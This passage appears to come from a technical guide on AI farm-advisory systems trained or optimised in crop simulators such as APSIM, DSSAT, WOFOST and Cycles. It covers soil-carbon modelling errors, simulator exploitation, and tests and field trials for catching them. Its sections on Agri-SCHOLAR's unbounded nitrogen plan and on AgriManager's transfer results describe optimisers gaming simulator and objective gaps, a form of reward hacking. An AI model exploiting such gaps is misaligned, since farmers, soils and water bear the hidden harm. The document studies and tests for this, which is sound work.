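The four simulators that appear most often in farm advisory research differ mainly in how they treat carbon and nitrogen. APSIM divides soil carbon into three pools that decay at different speeds. DSSAT uses two or five, depending on which soil module the user picks (Couëdel, Falconnier and colleagues, 2024, *Long-term soil organic carbon and crop yield feedbacks*). The table describes the usual versions, but researchers have written extra modules to fill some of the gaps, so a vendor's version may do more.

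| Slow process | APSIM | DSSAT | WOFOST | Cycles | Common training environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil carbon | Three pools | Two or five pools | Newer versions only | Yes | Carries over only in multi-year tasks |
| Nitrate leaching | Yes | Yes | Newer versions only | Yes | Available in some, often left out of the reward |
| Erosion | Optional module | Not standard | Not standard | Not standard | Off |
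| Acidification | Not standard | Not standard | Not standard | Not standard | Off |
| Salinity | Optional module | Not standard | Not standard | Not standard | Off |
| Compaction | Not standard | Not standard | Not standard | Not standard | Off |
| Soil life | One pool of microbes | Only as decay of organic matter | Not standard | Only as decay of organic matter | No species or diversity |
| Pests and diseases | Not standard | User enters the damage | Not standard | Not standard | Off |

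Developers often choose a simulator for reasons other than its ability to represent slow harms. Solow and colleagues compared nine simulators by model type, nutrients, water, crop types and programming language, but didn't list any slow harms. Their own environment, which runs on WOFOST, can penalise fertiliser that washes off the surface, but it doesn't count the soil that washes off with it.

A training environment can also switch off a process that its simulator includes. In the WOFOST tasks that Gui and colleagues set, the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of any input that the program can't apply. On the same maize fields, an untreated crop scored 0.12 when the program could apply nitrogen and water, but 2.77 when it could apply only water, because the simulator then supplied all the nutrients the crop could use. An irrigation program trained this way can't learn that excess water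 washes away nitrogen the crop needs.

The missing processes can affect yields within a few years. In an 18-year experiment at Embu in Kenya, some maize plots received nitrogen fertiliser but no manure. Couëdel and colleagues simulated those plots with 16 models, and the median increasingly overestimated the yield towards the end, by as much as 3.7 tonnes per hectare. They suggest that the fertiliser had acidified the soil and harmed the maize, an effect the models represent poorly. An optimiser using those models would recommend the fertiliser without accounting for this damage.

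Updates can also change the simulator's results. Version 1.4.1 of Cycles let the soil layers change thickness as they gained or lost organic matter, and a later release fixed water-balance errors caused by this change (Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Cycles*). A vendor who updates the simulator should rerun the old tests.

### When every season starts from the same soil

A simulator that resets the soil returns its water, nitrogen and carbon to the same starting values before each season. Under plan A from the previous section, income should fall by 1% a year, but in this simulator it stays at $1,000 per hectare. Over 20 years, plan A then totals $20,000 per hectare, and plan B, at a steady $950 a year, totals $19,000. If the simulator instead carries the soil's condition over from one season to the next, plan A totals only about $18,200, so plan B is better.

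Changing the horizon or discount rate cannot correct the first result, because the decline never happens in the simulation. A penalty for each season's carbon loss, like Agri-SCHOLAR's, can make up for this only if the developer has another way to estimate how much that loss will reduce later harvests.

Resetting the soil makes sense in some studies. Climate researchers do it to separate the effects of weather from those of changing soil. A system that gives advice for one season should also start from this spring's soil test rather than a simulated guess. But it is a mistake to string together seasons that all start from the same soil and present the result as a long-term forecast.

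*Soil Organic Carbon and Nitrogen Feedbacks on Crop Yields under Climate Change* (Basso, Dumont and colleagues, 2018) measured how much resetting the soil every year changes simulated yields. The study ran seven wheat models and five maize models over 30 years at eight sites around the world, once with the soil reset every year and once with the soil carried over. With the climate 3°C warmer and the soil carried over, average yields fell by 13% for wheat and 19% for maize. The declining soil accounted for an extra loss of about 4% in wheat and 5% in maize, which did not appear in the runs with resetting.

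Those are averages over 30 years. If the extra loss grew steadily from zero, it would have reached about 8 to 10% by the last year. Both sets of results are simulated, so comparing them shows how much resetting changes the forecast, but not which forecast is right. The comparison also concerns warming rather than farm advice. Resetting can also hide improvement. Without warming, the simulated French site gained carbon because the crops returned more residue to the soil.

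Multi-year training doesn't fully solve the problem. In Turchetta and colleagues' rotation task, the soil carries over from year to year for nearly two decades, but every run begins with the same soil. In Gui and colleagues' DSSAT task, each run covers one season at a single site with one fixed soil profile. A policy trained like this may give poor advice on a depleted field because it has had little or no practice on one. Starting the training runs from a mixture of good and depleted soils would help and take little effort.

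Longer simulations take more computing time. Solow and colleagues timed a season of maize at 0.34 seconds in their environment and 2.08 seconds in CyclesGym, so a million seasons on one machine would take four days in theirs and 24 days in CyclesGym. Training can require millions of runs, which gives developers a reason to prefer fast simulators and short horizons.

### How accurate the simulated carbon is

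The African comparison by Couëdel and colleagues is the best test of both yield and soil carbon in the research reviewed here, because it followed real plots for 9 to 18 years without resetting the simulated soil. It used maize experiments at four sites in Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya and Zimbabwe. Each site had plots with no fertiliser, with nitrogen alone, with manure or compost alone, and with both. In the first round, the modelling teams received the weather, starting soil, management and dates of the crop's growth stages. In the second, they also received the measured yields and soil carbon, and could adjust their models to fit.

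| Error, relative to the measured average | Before fitting | After fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Average yield, median of 16 models | 48% | 18% |
| Average yield, single models | 42–150% | 17–76% |
| Final topsoil carbon, median of 16 models | 22% | 14% |
| Final topsoil carbon, single models | 17–90% | 9–39% (leaving out one model) |

The models' lower percentage errors for carbon than for yield don't show that they predict carbon changes well. Carbon changes slowly and the models start from a measured value, so a model that predicts no change can still have a small error. In the earlier example of the farmer who sells the straw, carbon falls from 60 to 57.3 tonnes per hectare in ten years. A model that predicted no change would miss the entire loss but be wrong by less than 5%. A 14% error on that field would be about 8 tonnes per hectare, three times the loss the model is supposed to detect.

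Some of the error cancels when a developer uses the same model to compare two plans. If a model puts carbon 8 tonnes too high under both, the difference between them can still be right. This works only if the model responds correctly to what the farmer does. The unfertilised plots are a good test of that. At two of the four sites, both carbon and yield fell significantly on those plots. Only seven of the 16 models reproduced the joint decline at one of these sites and eight at the other, while 15 correctly showed no joint decline at the two sites where none occurred.

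Three of the models simulated a sharp loss of soil carbon at the site in Côte d'Ivoire with no loss of yield. In an advisory system, this would make it look as though a farmer could deplete the soil without reducing yields.

In the comparison, APSIM did not consistently simulate lower soil carbon where the crop produced fewer roots, and in some runs carbon rose without releasing any more nitrogen. These results come from an older version of APSIM at African sites, so they may not explain why the carbon penalty in Agri-SCHOLAR was so small, but they are a good reason to check. The comparison included DSSAT with two different soil modules, but not Cycles or WOFOST. Turchetta and colleagues cite earlier work in which Cycles simulated soil carbon and nitrogen accurately.

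Soil carbon models are more accurate when there is no crop to simulate. Farina, Sándor and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble modelling, uncertainty and robust predictions of organic carbon*, compared 26 models with measurements from seven plots in Europe and Russia that scientists had kept free of plants for decades. The plots averaged 36.0 tonnes of carbon per hectare when last measured. With generic settings, the models' median was 39.2 tonnes, or 9% too high. Fitting the models to each site lowered the median to 36.8 tonnes.

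Farina and colleagues considered this a marginal gain for a lot of extra work, which is reasonable if the aim is a continental average. The gain matters more when advising a single farm, because the generic settings understated how much the sites differed. The standard deviation across sites was 19.7 tonnes in the measurements, 15.5 with generic settings and 19.8 after fitting. Errors at different sites can also cancel out, so the average can be right even when the estimates for individual farms are wrong.

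A bare plot tests only how well the model predicts decay. On a farm, the model must also predict how much carbon the crop adds, which is harder. *Multi-modelling predictions show high uncertainty of required carbon input changes* used six models at 16 long-term European experiments to estimate how much extra organic matter would raise soil carbon by 0.4% a year, and the estimates were very uncertain. A system that tells a farmer how much straw or manure to add to build up carbon has to make the same estimate.

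Newer training environments haven't supplied better evidence. In 2025, Solow and colleagues improved WOFOSTGym's calibration for the dates of grape growth stages, reducing the combined error for three stages from 17.3 to 15.6 days, averaged over ten varieties. That is useful for a vineyard, but it doesn't make the soil simulation more accurate. In November 2026, Gui and colleagues still evaluated all their policies in simulation and described farm tests as the next step.

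### Why a model can be right about yield and wrong about carbon

Modellers calibrate a simulator by adjusting its settings until its output matches measurements. Most farms have yield records but few have repeated measurements of soil carbon, so modellers usually match yield, even though very different soils can produce the same yield.

Suppose a crop gets 60 kg of nitrogen per hectare from the soil in a year. A modeller could reproduce this with a store of 6,000 kg that decays by 1% a year, or with a store of 600 kg that decays by 10%. The first harvest would be the same, but without fresh organic matter, the large store would still release about 49 kg a year after 20 years, and the small one only 8 kg. A few seasons of yields might not show which is right, especially on a well-fertilised field, where the crop hardly needs the soil's nitrogen.

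Real models disagree by at least this much. On the Embu plots without manure, the soil released between 10 and 260 kg of nitrogen per hectare a year, depending on the model. Couëdel and colleagues also found that each tonne of soil carbon supplied 10.6 kg of nitrogen a year in one model, but only 1.2 to 2.5 kg in several others. If a field lost 5 tonnes of carbon, the next crop would therefore get 53 kg less nitrogen according to the first model and 6 to 13 kg less according to the others. Advice based on the first model would strongly favour protecting the soil, while the others would provide little reason to do so.

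Roots cause a similar problem. Stalks and leaves were removed at all four sites, so roots were the only part of the crop that added carbon. On the unfertilised plots, the models' estimates of root growth ranged from 0.2 to 1.5 tonnes per hectare a year, and grain weight can't be used to correct them.

In the first round of the comparison, some models, including DSSAT with its simpler soil module, were among the best at simulating yield and among the worst at simulating soil carbon. EPIC had the opposite result. After the teams fitted their models to both yield and carbon measurements, the models that did well on one generally did well on the other. Accurate yield estimates are therefore weak evidence of accurate carbon estimates unless the modeller has also fitted the model to carbon measurements.

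### How the starting pools decide the trend

A soil test measures total carbon, but a simulator requires separate amounts for the carbon that decays quickly, slowly and hardly at all. Someone has to assume the split, and that assumption can determine whether forecast soil carbon rises or falls.

Take the field that holds 60 tonnes of carbon per hectare and receives 0.9 tonnes of lasting carbon a year. Suppose part of the 60 tonnes is inert, meaning that it never decays, and the rest decays at 2% a year:

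| Inert carbon assumed (t/ha) | Carbon that decays (t/ha) | Total after 20 years (t/ha) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 55.1 | −4.9 |
| 15 | 45 | 60.0 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 64.9 | +4.9 |

All three forecasts use the same soil test, farming and decay rate. In each, the decaying part moves towards its steady state of 45 tonnes, and the assumed split determines whether it falls or rises to get there. A vendor could choose the last row and truthfully report that the model matches the soil test and predicts a gain.

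Modellers often set the pools with a spin-up, in which they run the simulator for thousands of simulated years under the field's past management until the carbon stops changing, then use the resulting pools. This assumes that the real soil's carbon had also stopped changing. If a field is still losing its prairie carbon, a spin-up under ordinary farming would start the simulated soil in balance and miss the loss. Other modellers estimate the pools from the soil's texture. In the African comparison, each team used its own method, which probably added to the disagreement.

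Couëdel and colleagues found no significant relationship between the number of pools in a model and its accuracy, and a separate pool for microbes made no difference either. Extra pools also need extra measurements to set them, which few sites have. A record of past land use, with several carbon measurements spread over a decade or more, is more useful than a complicated model.

### What averaging and local calibration can fix

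One good way modellers handle these disagreements is to run several models and use the median, because the models' separate errors partly cancel. After fitting, only one of the 16 models, DayCent, beat the median for average yield. Six, including DayCent, beat it for final carbon. An earlier comparison of soil carbon models, cited by Couëdel and colleagues, found that the median did better than individual models in 92% of cases. A buyer rarely knows beforehand which model will be best, so the median is a sensible choice.

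The other reply is to calibrate the models locally, which reduced the error of their median prediction from 48 to 18% for yield and from 22 to 14% for carbon. However, the researchers scored the models on the same yield and carbon measurements that the teams had fitted them to. The lower figures therefore measure how well the models can match past data, and a farm without long records should expect errors closer to the higher figures. Fitting the models to every year's yield may also have hidden a drift in the yield forecasts. Even after fitting, the carbon forecasts became less accurate over time and the models increasingly disagreed, especially on plots that received manure or compost.

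Both methods work for average yield over many years and for total carbon in the topsoil. They were much worse at distinguishing good years from bad. After calibration, the median explained only 47% of the variation in yield, so the models can't yet estimate a farmer's risk of a failed crop at those sites. The models may do better with more detailed measurements during the season, such as leaf area and soil moisture, which helped in shorter experiments elsewhere.

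The comparison did not test nitrate leaching, erosion or salinity. The models' estimates of the nitrogen released by the soil differed so much that their leaching estimates are probably uncertain too. Averaging the models' results also can't make up for a process that all the models lack. At Embu, the median of 16 models that represent acidification poorly still overestimated the yield on acidifying soil.

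If several models agree that keeping the straw leaves more carbon in the soil than selling it, that is good evidence for the ranking, even if they disagree about the number of tonnes. The ranking can be enough for useful advice, but a payment per tonne of carbon requires a much more accurate estimate of the amount.

### Questions to put to a vendor

1. **Which simulator and version does the system use, and which soil processes are switched on?** The vendor should also say which nutrients the simulator treats as unlimited.
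2. **Does the soil carry over from one season to the next?** Ask for a 20-year run in which the farmer sells all the straw and adds no manure or fertiliser. On most soils, carbon and yield should both fall. If yield stays flat while carbon drops, the system sees no cost in running down the soil.
3. **What condition was the soil in at the start of training and testing?** Ask to see the advice for the same field with a fifth less carbon.
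4. **How did you divide the starting carbon into pools?** The vendor should be able to show the 20-year trend under at least two other plausible splits. If the trend changes direction, the system shouldn't promise a gain.
5. **What measurements did you calibrate the simulator against?** Growth-stage dates, yields and soil carbon are very different answers. The measurements should also come from soils and a climate like the buyer's.
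6. **How large was the error in years that you did not use for calibration?** The answer should give separate errors for yield, change in carbon and leaching. An error of 8 tonnes of carbon is too large to support a claimed gain of 3.
7. **Do other simulators rank the plans in the same order?** If they don't, the farmer should see the disagreement.
8. **Which kinds of damage can't the simulator predict, and how does the system deal with them?** For acidification, a regular pH test and a rule for liming would be a good answer. For salt, it could be a yearly measurement, and for erosion a rule against leaving the soil bare over winter.

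## Test whether the optimiser exploits the simulator

A simulator can predict ordinary farming well and still be badly wrong about the plan an optimiser picks. That plan may be the best one, or it may score well only because of an error in the simulator or the objective. The second case is called simulator exploitation.

### Why a search finds the errors

In the illustrative wheat field, a small error in the simulator leads the optimiser to recommend too much nitrogen. Suppose the farmer usually applies 180 kg of nitrogen per hectare. The simulator predicts the yield at that rate perfectly, so a check there would find no error. Above 180 kg, it overestimates the yield by 3 kg of grain for each extra kilogram of nitrogen. The optimiser will then recommend 282 kg and predict a net gain worth 0.24 tonnes of grain per hectare. In reality, the farmer loses the value of 0.06 tonnes per hectare,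 which is less than 1% of the net return and easy to miss. The extra fertiliser also leaves about 90 kg more surplus nitrogen per hectare.

Random errors also cause problems, even if they average out to zero. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered three options that are all worth zero, with estimates that are typically off by one unit. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85 (EA Forum, *Optimizer's curse*), so anyone who picks that option should expect to be disappointed. The average overestimate grows to about 2.5 units with 100 options and 3.2 with 1,000. If a simulator is typically wrong by $200 per hectare, the best-looking of 1,000 equally good plans will seem about $650 per hectare better than it is.

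The exaggeration would usually be smaller on a farm, because similar plans share many of the same errors. But the number of tries is realistic, since Agri-SCHOLAR runs at least 1,000 simulated seasons to produce 18 weeks of advice.

Developers often make this worse by using the same model to choose a plan and to estimate its gains. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found that 53 of 55 papers in a leading management journal did this. They then simulated a real problem, assigning refugees to cities, but set it up so that no method could raise employment above the level reached by random assignment. The usual scoring method still showed gains of around 60%. Using an accurate model didn't prevent these false gains, and neither did fitting separate models to choose and score the assignments. Their models were statistical,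 while crop simulators are built mostly from equations about plants and soil, but an optimiser can exploit errors in either.

The problem is worst for harms that the simulator leaves out. If the simulator exaggerates yield, the farmer finds out at harvest, but if it omits acidification, the results won't show how much the optimiser's plan acidifies the soil for a few more kilograms of grain.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this. They assume that people care about several things that compete for limited resources, and that the objective counts only some of them. If the optimiser settles on a final answer, everything the objective leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level, because the optimiser could trade anything above that level for more of something the objective counts.

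Farms don't fully meet these assumptions. In the English wheat trials, cutting wasted nitrogen helped both profit and water, so the two were not yet competing. A system that controls only urea and irrigation also can't plough up a meadow. The theorem is most relevant once the waste is gone and the system controls many decisions. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the same framework and finds conditions under which an objective can lead to disastrous results even when it covers everything people care about, so adding every harm to the objective is not a complete defence.

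### Agri-SCHOLAR's results

Charan and colleagues tested Agri-SCHOLAR on 11 simulated seasons of monsoon maize, from 2015 to 2025, at one irrigated and one rainfed site in South Asia. The program's objective is profit minus a price for five harms. Each week it received the weather so far, an imperfect seven-day forecast, and weather from the most similar earlier year to stand in for the rest of the season. It then planned all the remaining weeks but issued advice only for the current one. The researchers then ran the whole season's advice and the regional package of practices through APSIM with the actual weather.

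Yield was higher under Agri-SCHOLAR in every season at both sites, by an average of 15.2% at the irrigated site and 22.4% at the rainfed one. At the irrigated site, nitrate leaching fell by 52.7% and the total penalty for the five harms by 46.1%. At the rainfed site the penalty fell by only 2.8%, probably because rain, which the program can't control, causes most of the drainage there.

Planning with uncertain weather and scoring with the real weather stops the program from exploiting forecast errors that happen to favour it. But APSIM was used both to choose and to score the advice, so the test does not protect against errors in APSIM itself.

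The package of practices was also a weak baseline, because it is a fixed calendar. In 2023, 332 mm of rain fell at the irrigated site in the first weeks of the season, but the simulated farmer still irrigated in weeks 0, 2 and 4, when many real farmers would have left the pump off.

That season had the largest gain, 2,509 kg per hectare, and Charan and colleagues describe it in detail. They write that the package of practices used about 77% more nitrogen than Agri-SCHOLAR, but their own figures contradict this:

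| Nitrogen applied in 2023 (kg/ha) | Agri-SCHOLAR | Package of practices |
|---|---|---|
| At sowing | 95 (59 in urea, 36 in DAP) | 50 |
| Later doses | 121 | 100 |
| Total | 216 | 150 |

DAP is diammonium phosphate, a fertiliser that is 18% nitrogen, so the 200 kg applied at sowing contained 36 kg of nitrogen. Agri-SCHOLAR used 44% more nitrogen than the package, or 20% more if the DAP is left out. The 77% figure would be right only if Agri-SCHOLAR had applied about 85 kg of nitrogen. The comparison of water use is correct, with one irrigation against six.

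At roughly 12 kg of nitrogen per tonne of maize, the harvest removed about 132 kg under Agri-SCHOLAR and 102 kg under the package, leaving surpluses of about 84 kg and 48 kg. Only 12.9 kg of Agri-SCHOLAR's nitrogen leached by the end of the season, because the program timed its doses well and irrigated little. Some of the rest may have escaped as gas, and much of it was probably still in the soil or the stalks. Later rain could wash that nitrogen out, and a one-season score doesn't include that loss.

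### What happened without the bounds

Agri-SCHOLAR's language models draw on agronomic literature to set bounds on each dose. To see what these bounds contributed, Charan and colleagues replaced them at the irrigated site with fixed, looser ones, and then removed the upper limits altogether:

| Bounds on each dose | Yield (kg/ha) | Net profit ($/ha) | Production cost ($/ha) | Penalty for harms ($/ha) |
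|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by language models | 7,461 | 7,025 | 470 | 267 |
| Fixed and loose | 7,615 | 7,200 | 401 | 321 |
| None | 7,083 | 1,683 | 4,451 | 1,234 |

With loose bounds, yield rose by 2.1% and net profit by 2.5%, but the penalty rose by 20.1%. Some of the plans were bad in ways that APSIM can't detect. In 2019 the program applied 190 kg of nitrogen at planting, when seedlings can take up very little and ammonia from the urea can injure them. In 2024 it recommended 2.8 kg per hectare, which is too little to spread evenly. The program was clearly exploiting the simulator, because these plans scored well in APSIM but would not work as well in a real field.

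The averages are weaker evidence, because in single seasons each version out-yielded the other by up to about 3,400 kg. An average gain of 154 kg could easily be chance. Leaching rose by only 6% and drainage by 5%, and together these increases explain about a fifth of the higher penalty.

The language models' bounds may also have been too tight. Charan and colleagues say the bounds slightly reduced simulated profit in some seasons, but in 2016 the loosely bounded version earned about $3,600 more per hectare. The extra profit could come from a better plan or from exploiting the simulator more effectively, and simulating it in APSIM can't show which. Charan and colleagues warn that simulated gains from loose bounds are not evidence of better advice, and the warning applies equally to the 15.2% and 22.4% gains.

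Without bounds, mean net profit fell by 76%. The worst case was 2019, when the program applied 6,062 kg of nitrogen per hectare (the amount in 13 tonnes of urea) and about six metres of water in the first week. Predicted earnings were $6,421 per hectare, but under the real weather 3,271 kg of nitrate leached and the season ended with a loss of $2,887.

The simulated maize still yielded 6,927 kg, the same as under both bounded versions, although a real crop would have died. Only 819 mm of water drained below the roots. Most of the rest presumably ran off the field, and the objective has no penalty for run-off.

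The penalty for excess nitrogen also seems to have failed. Under the published formula, a dose of 6,062 kg, averaged over a season of about 120 days, should have added a penalty of roughly $5,000. The total reported penalty was $4,778, and leaching and drainage account for about $4,680 of it, which leaves at most about $100 for excess nitrogen. Anyone reusing this objective should check the excess nitrogen term first.

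This plan was probably a failure of the search as well as of the simulator. The nitrogen and water cost about $4,700 at the system's own prices, and a few hundred kilograms of nitrogen would almost certainly have produced the same simulated yield for far less. The optimiser tried only about 90 plans in each round of that week's search, over an unlimited range, so it may never have tried a sensible dose. A stronger optimiser would have avoided this plan, but it would also have been better at finding plans like the ones under loose bounds, which look reasonable and are harder to catch.

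Bounds are therefore useful, but they don't correct the simulator's errors. They also depend on the literature used to set them. If local guides recommend too much nitrogen, bounds based on them will also allow too much.

### Training in one simulator and testing in another

AgriManager, released in November 2026, provides a different kind of test. Gui and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to manage maize in one simulator, and then tested it in two others. A score of 0 means doing as well as applying nothing, and 1 means matching a simple scripted schedule. The schedules differ between simulators, so only scores in the same row are comparable:

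| Tested in | Not trained on farming | Trained in the same simulator | Trained in another simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| WOFOST | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.13 (DSSAT), 1.94 (Cycles) |
| Cycles | 0.98 | 1.08 | 0.89 (WOFOST), 0.85 (DSSAT) |
| DSSAT | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.45 (WOFOST), 0.31 (Cycles) |

In four of the six transfers, the model did worse after farm training than before it. It did better in the other two, both into DSSAT, but the untrained model had scored zero there because it never gave an answer in the required format. Training may therefore have helped mainly by teaching it the format.

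We would expect these results if the model had learned the peculiarities of one simulator, but they don't prove that it did. The site, the weather, the available actions and the information in the prompt changed along with the simulator. In Cycles, for instance, the model could apply nitrogen but not water. A cleaner test would change only the simulator's equations.

Gui and colleagues also removed soil moisture and the three soil nutrient readings from the prompt, which are readings that a farm without sensors or soil tests would lack. The model's average score fell to 0.94. With all the readings, or with other changes such as renamed fields or missing weather, it scored between 4.4 and 5.4. Without the soil readings, the three training runs scored 2.46, 0.67 and −0.30, so one did worse than applying nothing. A developer should therefore test a system with only the measurements its farmers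 will have.

A prompt could redirect the policy trained on yield alone to other goals. When asked to look after soil nutrients, it scored about 4.6, compared with 2.7 for the untrained model and 5.1 for a policy trained on several goals. Buyers can easily run a similar check by asking a system to save water. If it doesn't reduce irrigation, it is probably not using the stated goal.

### A test procedure

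A developer or buyer can look for exploitation in any advisory system that uses a simulator. The five tests below need no field trial, and each can find a problem that the others may miss.

**Widening the bounds can show whether the optimiser exploits the simulator.** The test runs the optimiser with its normal bounds, with bounds twice as wide, and with almost none. It allows more tries as the range grows and repeats each search from several random starting points. If the recommended dose always sits at the upper bound, the person or program that set the bound is in effect choosing the dose. If the score rises as the plans become stranger, the simulator or the objective probably has a gap. Each harm needs a separate check, because a good total score can hide a penalty that isn't working.

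One test is to score the recommended plan and the farmer's usual practice in a second simulator with the same soil, weather and permitted actions. If the plan beats usual practice by $1,000 per hectare in the first simulator but only $200 in the second, the optimiser may have exploited the first, or the second may be less sensitive to management. Evaluators can distinguish these by also optimising a plan in the second simulator and comparing it with usual practice in the first. If each plan loses most of its advantage when it moves, each search has probably exploited its own simulator.

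For nitrogen rates, a simpler version of this test changes only the shape of the yield curve. *Non-Linear Model-Based Sequential Decision-Making in Agriculture* (2025) generated yields from one kind of curve and had programs fit another. Every method lost more profit than when its curve was right, but methods that assumed yields level off in some way still beat those that assumed a straight line. An imperfect model can still be useful, then, but neither version of the test can detect a harm that both models leave out.

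Evaluators can score the same plan on simulated soil that is shallower, holds 20% less water, or releases half as much nitrogen. If the gain disappears when one of these properties changes, the farmer should measure that property before following the advice. Evaluators should then tell the system about the change and check whether it adjusts the plan sensibly.

Researchers have known about this weakness for years. *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2022) proposed varying the simulator's settings during training but left the experiments for later. Solow and colleagues also warn that good results in simulation may not carry over to the field. *CROPS* (2024) reports a test with small errors in the soil-water and temperature readings, in which the soil-water errors did not change the results. This test is useful for checking the effect of a faulty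 sensor, but it doesn't show how the advice would perform on a different soil.

**The simulation should run for 20 years without resetting the soil.** The system should give new advice every season, with the farmer's usual practice simulated alongside it under the same weather. This shows whether the advice depends on something that runs out or builds up. With a surplus like Agri-SCHOLAR's in 2023, about 1,700 kg of nitrogen per hectare would be left over after 20 years. As nitrogen builds up in the soil, either the system should recommend less or the simulation should show more escaping. If neither happens, the system isn't responding to the soil's condition or the simulator isn't accounting for all the nitrogen. Yields that start out good and then decline suggest that the advice is using up the soil's reserves.

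**An agronomist should read the most extreme plans.** These should be the plans with the largest and smallest doses, the biggest predicted gains, and the widest disagreement between simulators, because a random sample would be mostly ordinary advice. An agronomist would immediately question 190 kg of nitrogen at planting, and could explain what was missing from the simulator.

Unusual advice can still be right. In a greenhouse contest run by Wageningen University & Research, one team grew its plants at almost twice the density that most others used. Growers normally space plants further apart as they grow, but the crowded plants still yielded well and earned more per square metre, according to WUR's *Winner 4th Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge announced*. The agronomist should therefore give a reason for each objection. If the plan would cause a known kind of damage, the developer should add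 that damage to the simulator or forbid the action. If the plan only looks odd, it may deserve a small trial. After each repair, the developer should run the whole search again, because closing one gap can make another the most profitable.

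## Test the advice in the field and keep measuring the soil

A system that passes these tests still needs a field trial, because simulators leave out things that affect real fields. A trial can measure the effect on yield and fertiliser use within a season or two. The effect on the soil takes much longer to appear, so somebody has to keep measuring the soil long after an ordinary trial would end.

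### Strips, farms or long-term plots

In the cheapest trial, the farmer follows the advice on some strips of a field and usual practice on others, and the harvester records the yield. *Statistical Elements of a Successful Farm-scale Trial* (Cao, Rakshit and colleagues, 2026) simulated such trials to find how small an effect they can detect. On a field where yield typically varied by about 20% from place to place, four sets of 500 m strips had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4.9%. Ten sets of 200 m strips cover the same area and could detect a difference of 2.7%, so adding strips is better than lengthening them.

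In the illustrative wheat field, cutting nitrogen from 217 to 167 kg per hectare lowers yield by about 4%. The trial with four sets would often miss a loss that small, so a result of "no significant loss of yield" doesn't mean there was no loss. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this about the last season of their English wheat trials, where the margins of error were wide and they did not test whether the yields were equivalent.

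Two common mistakes can make useless advice look effective. The first is treating each of the hundreds of yield readings a harvester takes per strip as a separate test of the advice. In Cao and colleagues' simulations, this produced false positives in 32 to 40% of the trials where the treatment did nothing. The second is repeating the strips in the same order across the field, which produced false positives in up to 23% of such trials, because the pattern can line up with a natural fertility gradient. Randomizing the order prevents this second problem.

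It also helps to add strips with a range of fixed nitrogen rates, as Wang and colleagues did, because a trial that compares only the AI's rate with the farm's can't show whether both are too high. At one commercial site in 2025–26, the AI's plots received 220 kg of nitrogen per hectare, 24% less than the farm company's 290 kg. But every rate from 50 kg upwards gave a yield too close to the best one to tell them apart, and the grain reached the protein standard for bread at about 148 kg, so the AI may still have recommended much more than the crop needed.

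Strips can also show changes in the soil if they stay in the same place for years. They can't show the effect on groundwater, because all the strips share it, or what the farmer does elsewhere with the water saved, which caused the harm in Kansas.

Randomising whole farms or villages solves part of that problem. Researchers decide by lottery which farms or villages are offered the advice, then compare everyone who was offered it with everyone who wasn't, so the result includes farmers who ignored it. But farms differ from one another much more than strips do, so these trials need hundreds of farms.

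The third choice is to use existing long-term plots like Broadbalk. They have decades of soil records, but they test fixed practices, so they can show the effects of a practice the software often recommends, but not those of the software's changing advice. Even there, slow changes are hard to detect. Necpálová (2014) calculated how long it would take to detect a difference in soil carbon between ploughed and unploughed plots at 13 experimental sites in the American Midwest. With five replicates, the time ranged from 8 years to over 100.

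*CQUESST* (2024) fits a soil carbon model to measurements from a tillage trial and suggests this may detect differences a simple trend line would miss. The gain depends on the model being right, which is a concern because soil models disagree widely. A more direct approach would be to split some long-term plots and let an advisory system manage one half for ten years.

### Randomised trials of fertiliser advice

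One of the best trials tested a leaf colour chart, a plastic strip with four shades of green that a rice farmer holds against a leaf to see whether the crop needs nitrogen. Islam and Beg (2021), in *Rule-of-Thumb Instructions to Improve Fertilizer Management*, randomly assigned about 2,000 farming households in 105 Bangladeshi villages either to receive the chart and basic training or to carry on as usual. The instructions were a simple rule table. Farmers were to wait until 21 days after planting and then compare the leaves with the chart. If the leaves were too pale, they should apply about 67 kg of urea per hectare and check again in ten days. If not, they should check again in five.

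Farmers who were offered the chart used about 8% less urea over the season, or roughly 20 kg less per hectare (9 kg of nitrogen). Their yields rose by an estimated 3 to 7%, but the estimate was unstable, so Islam and Beg assumed no gain when they calculated the benefits. Each dollar spent on the programme still saved $1.80 of urea over two seasons.

The 8% is an average over everyone offered the chart, and only 56% of them said they had used it, compared with 5.5% of the control group. If the chart affected only the farmers who used it, they cut their urea by about 16%. The 8% is the better guide to what the programme would do for a district's water, but a vendor who reported only on active users would publish the 16%.

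Earlier trials of the chart were much smaller. Alam, Ladha and colleagues (2005), in *Leaf Color Chart for Managing Nitrogen Fertilizer in Lowland Rice in Bangladesh*, found consistent gains in yield and profit among 8 to 36 farmers a season. Islam and Beg's trial provides better evidence of what happens when ordinary farmers receive a chart and little supervision. But farmers reported their own urea use, and those told to use less may have under-reported it. The trial also covered only one season and did not measure soil or water.

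*The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of phone advice, with 13,675 rice farmers in eastern India. Farmers with access knew more, followed more of the recommended practices and had modestly higher yields. The benefit was concentrated in areas hit by bad weather, where they harvested up to 9% more and had up to 21% less severe crop loss. The team also used satellite images to estimate every farmer's yield, so the result does not depend entirely on what farmers remembered.

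Trials of AI chatbots are now under way, but neither of the two below lists a soil measurement among its outcomes. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) describes a registered trial of FarmerChat in 600 Kenyan villages. The trial will run until March 2027 and measure knowledge, farming practices, productivity and income. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* describes a similar trial of FarmerChat in 317 villages.

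*AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) describes a trial that will measure fertiliser investment and yield among 1,680 households in Nigeria. Every group, including the control group, receives a chatbot, so the trial can test whether explaining the risks changes what farmers spend, but not whether a chatbot is better than none.

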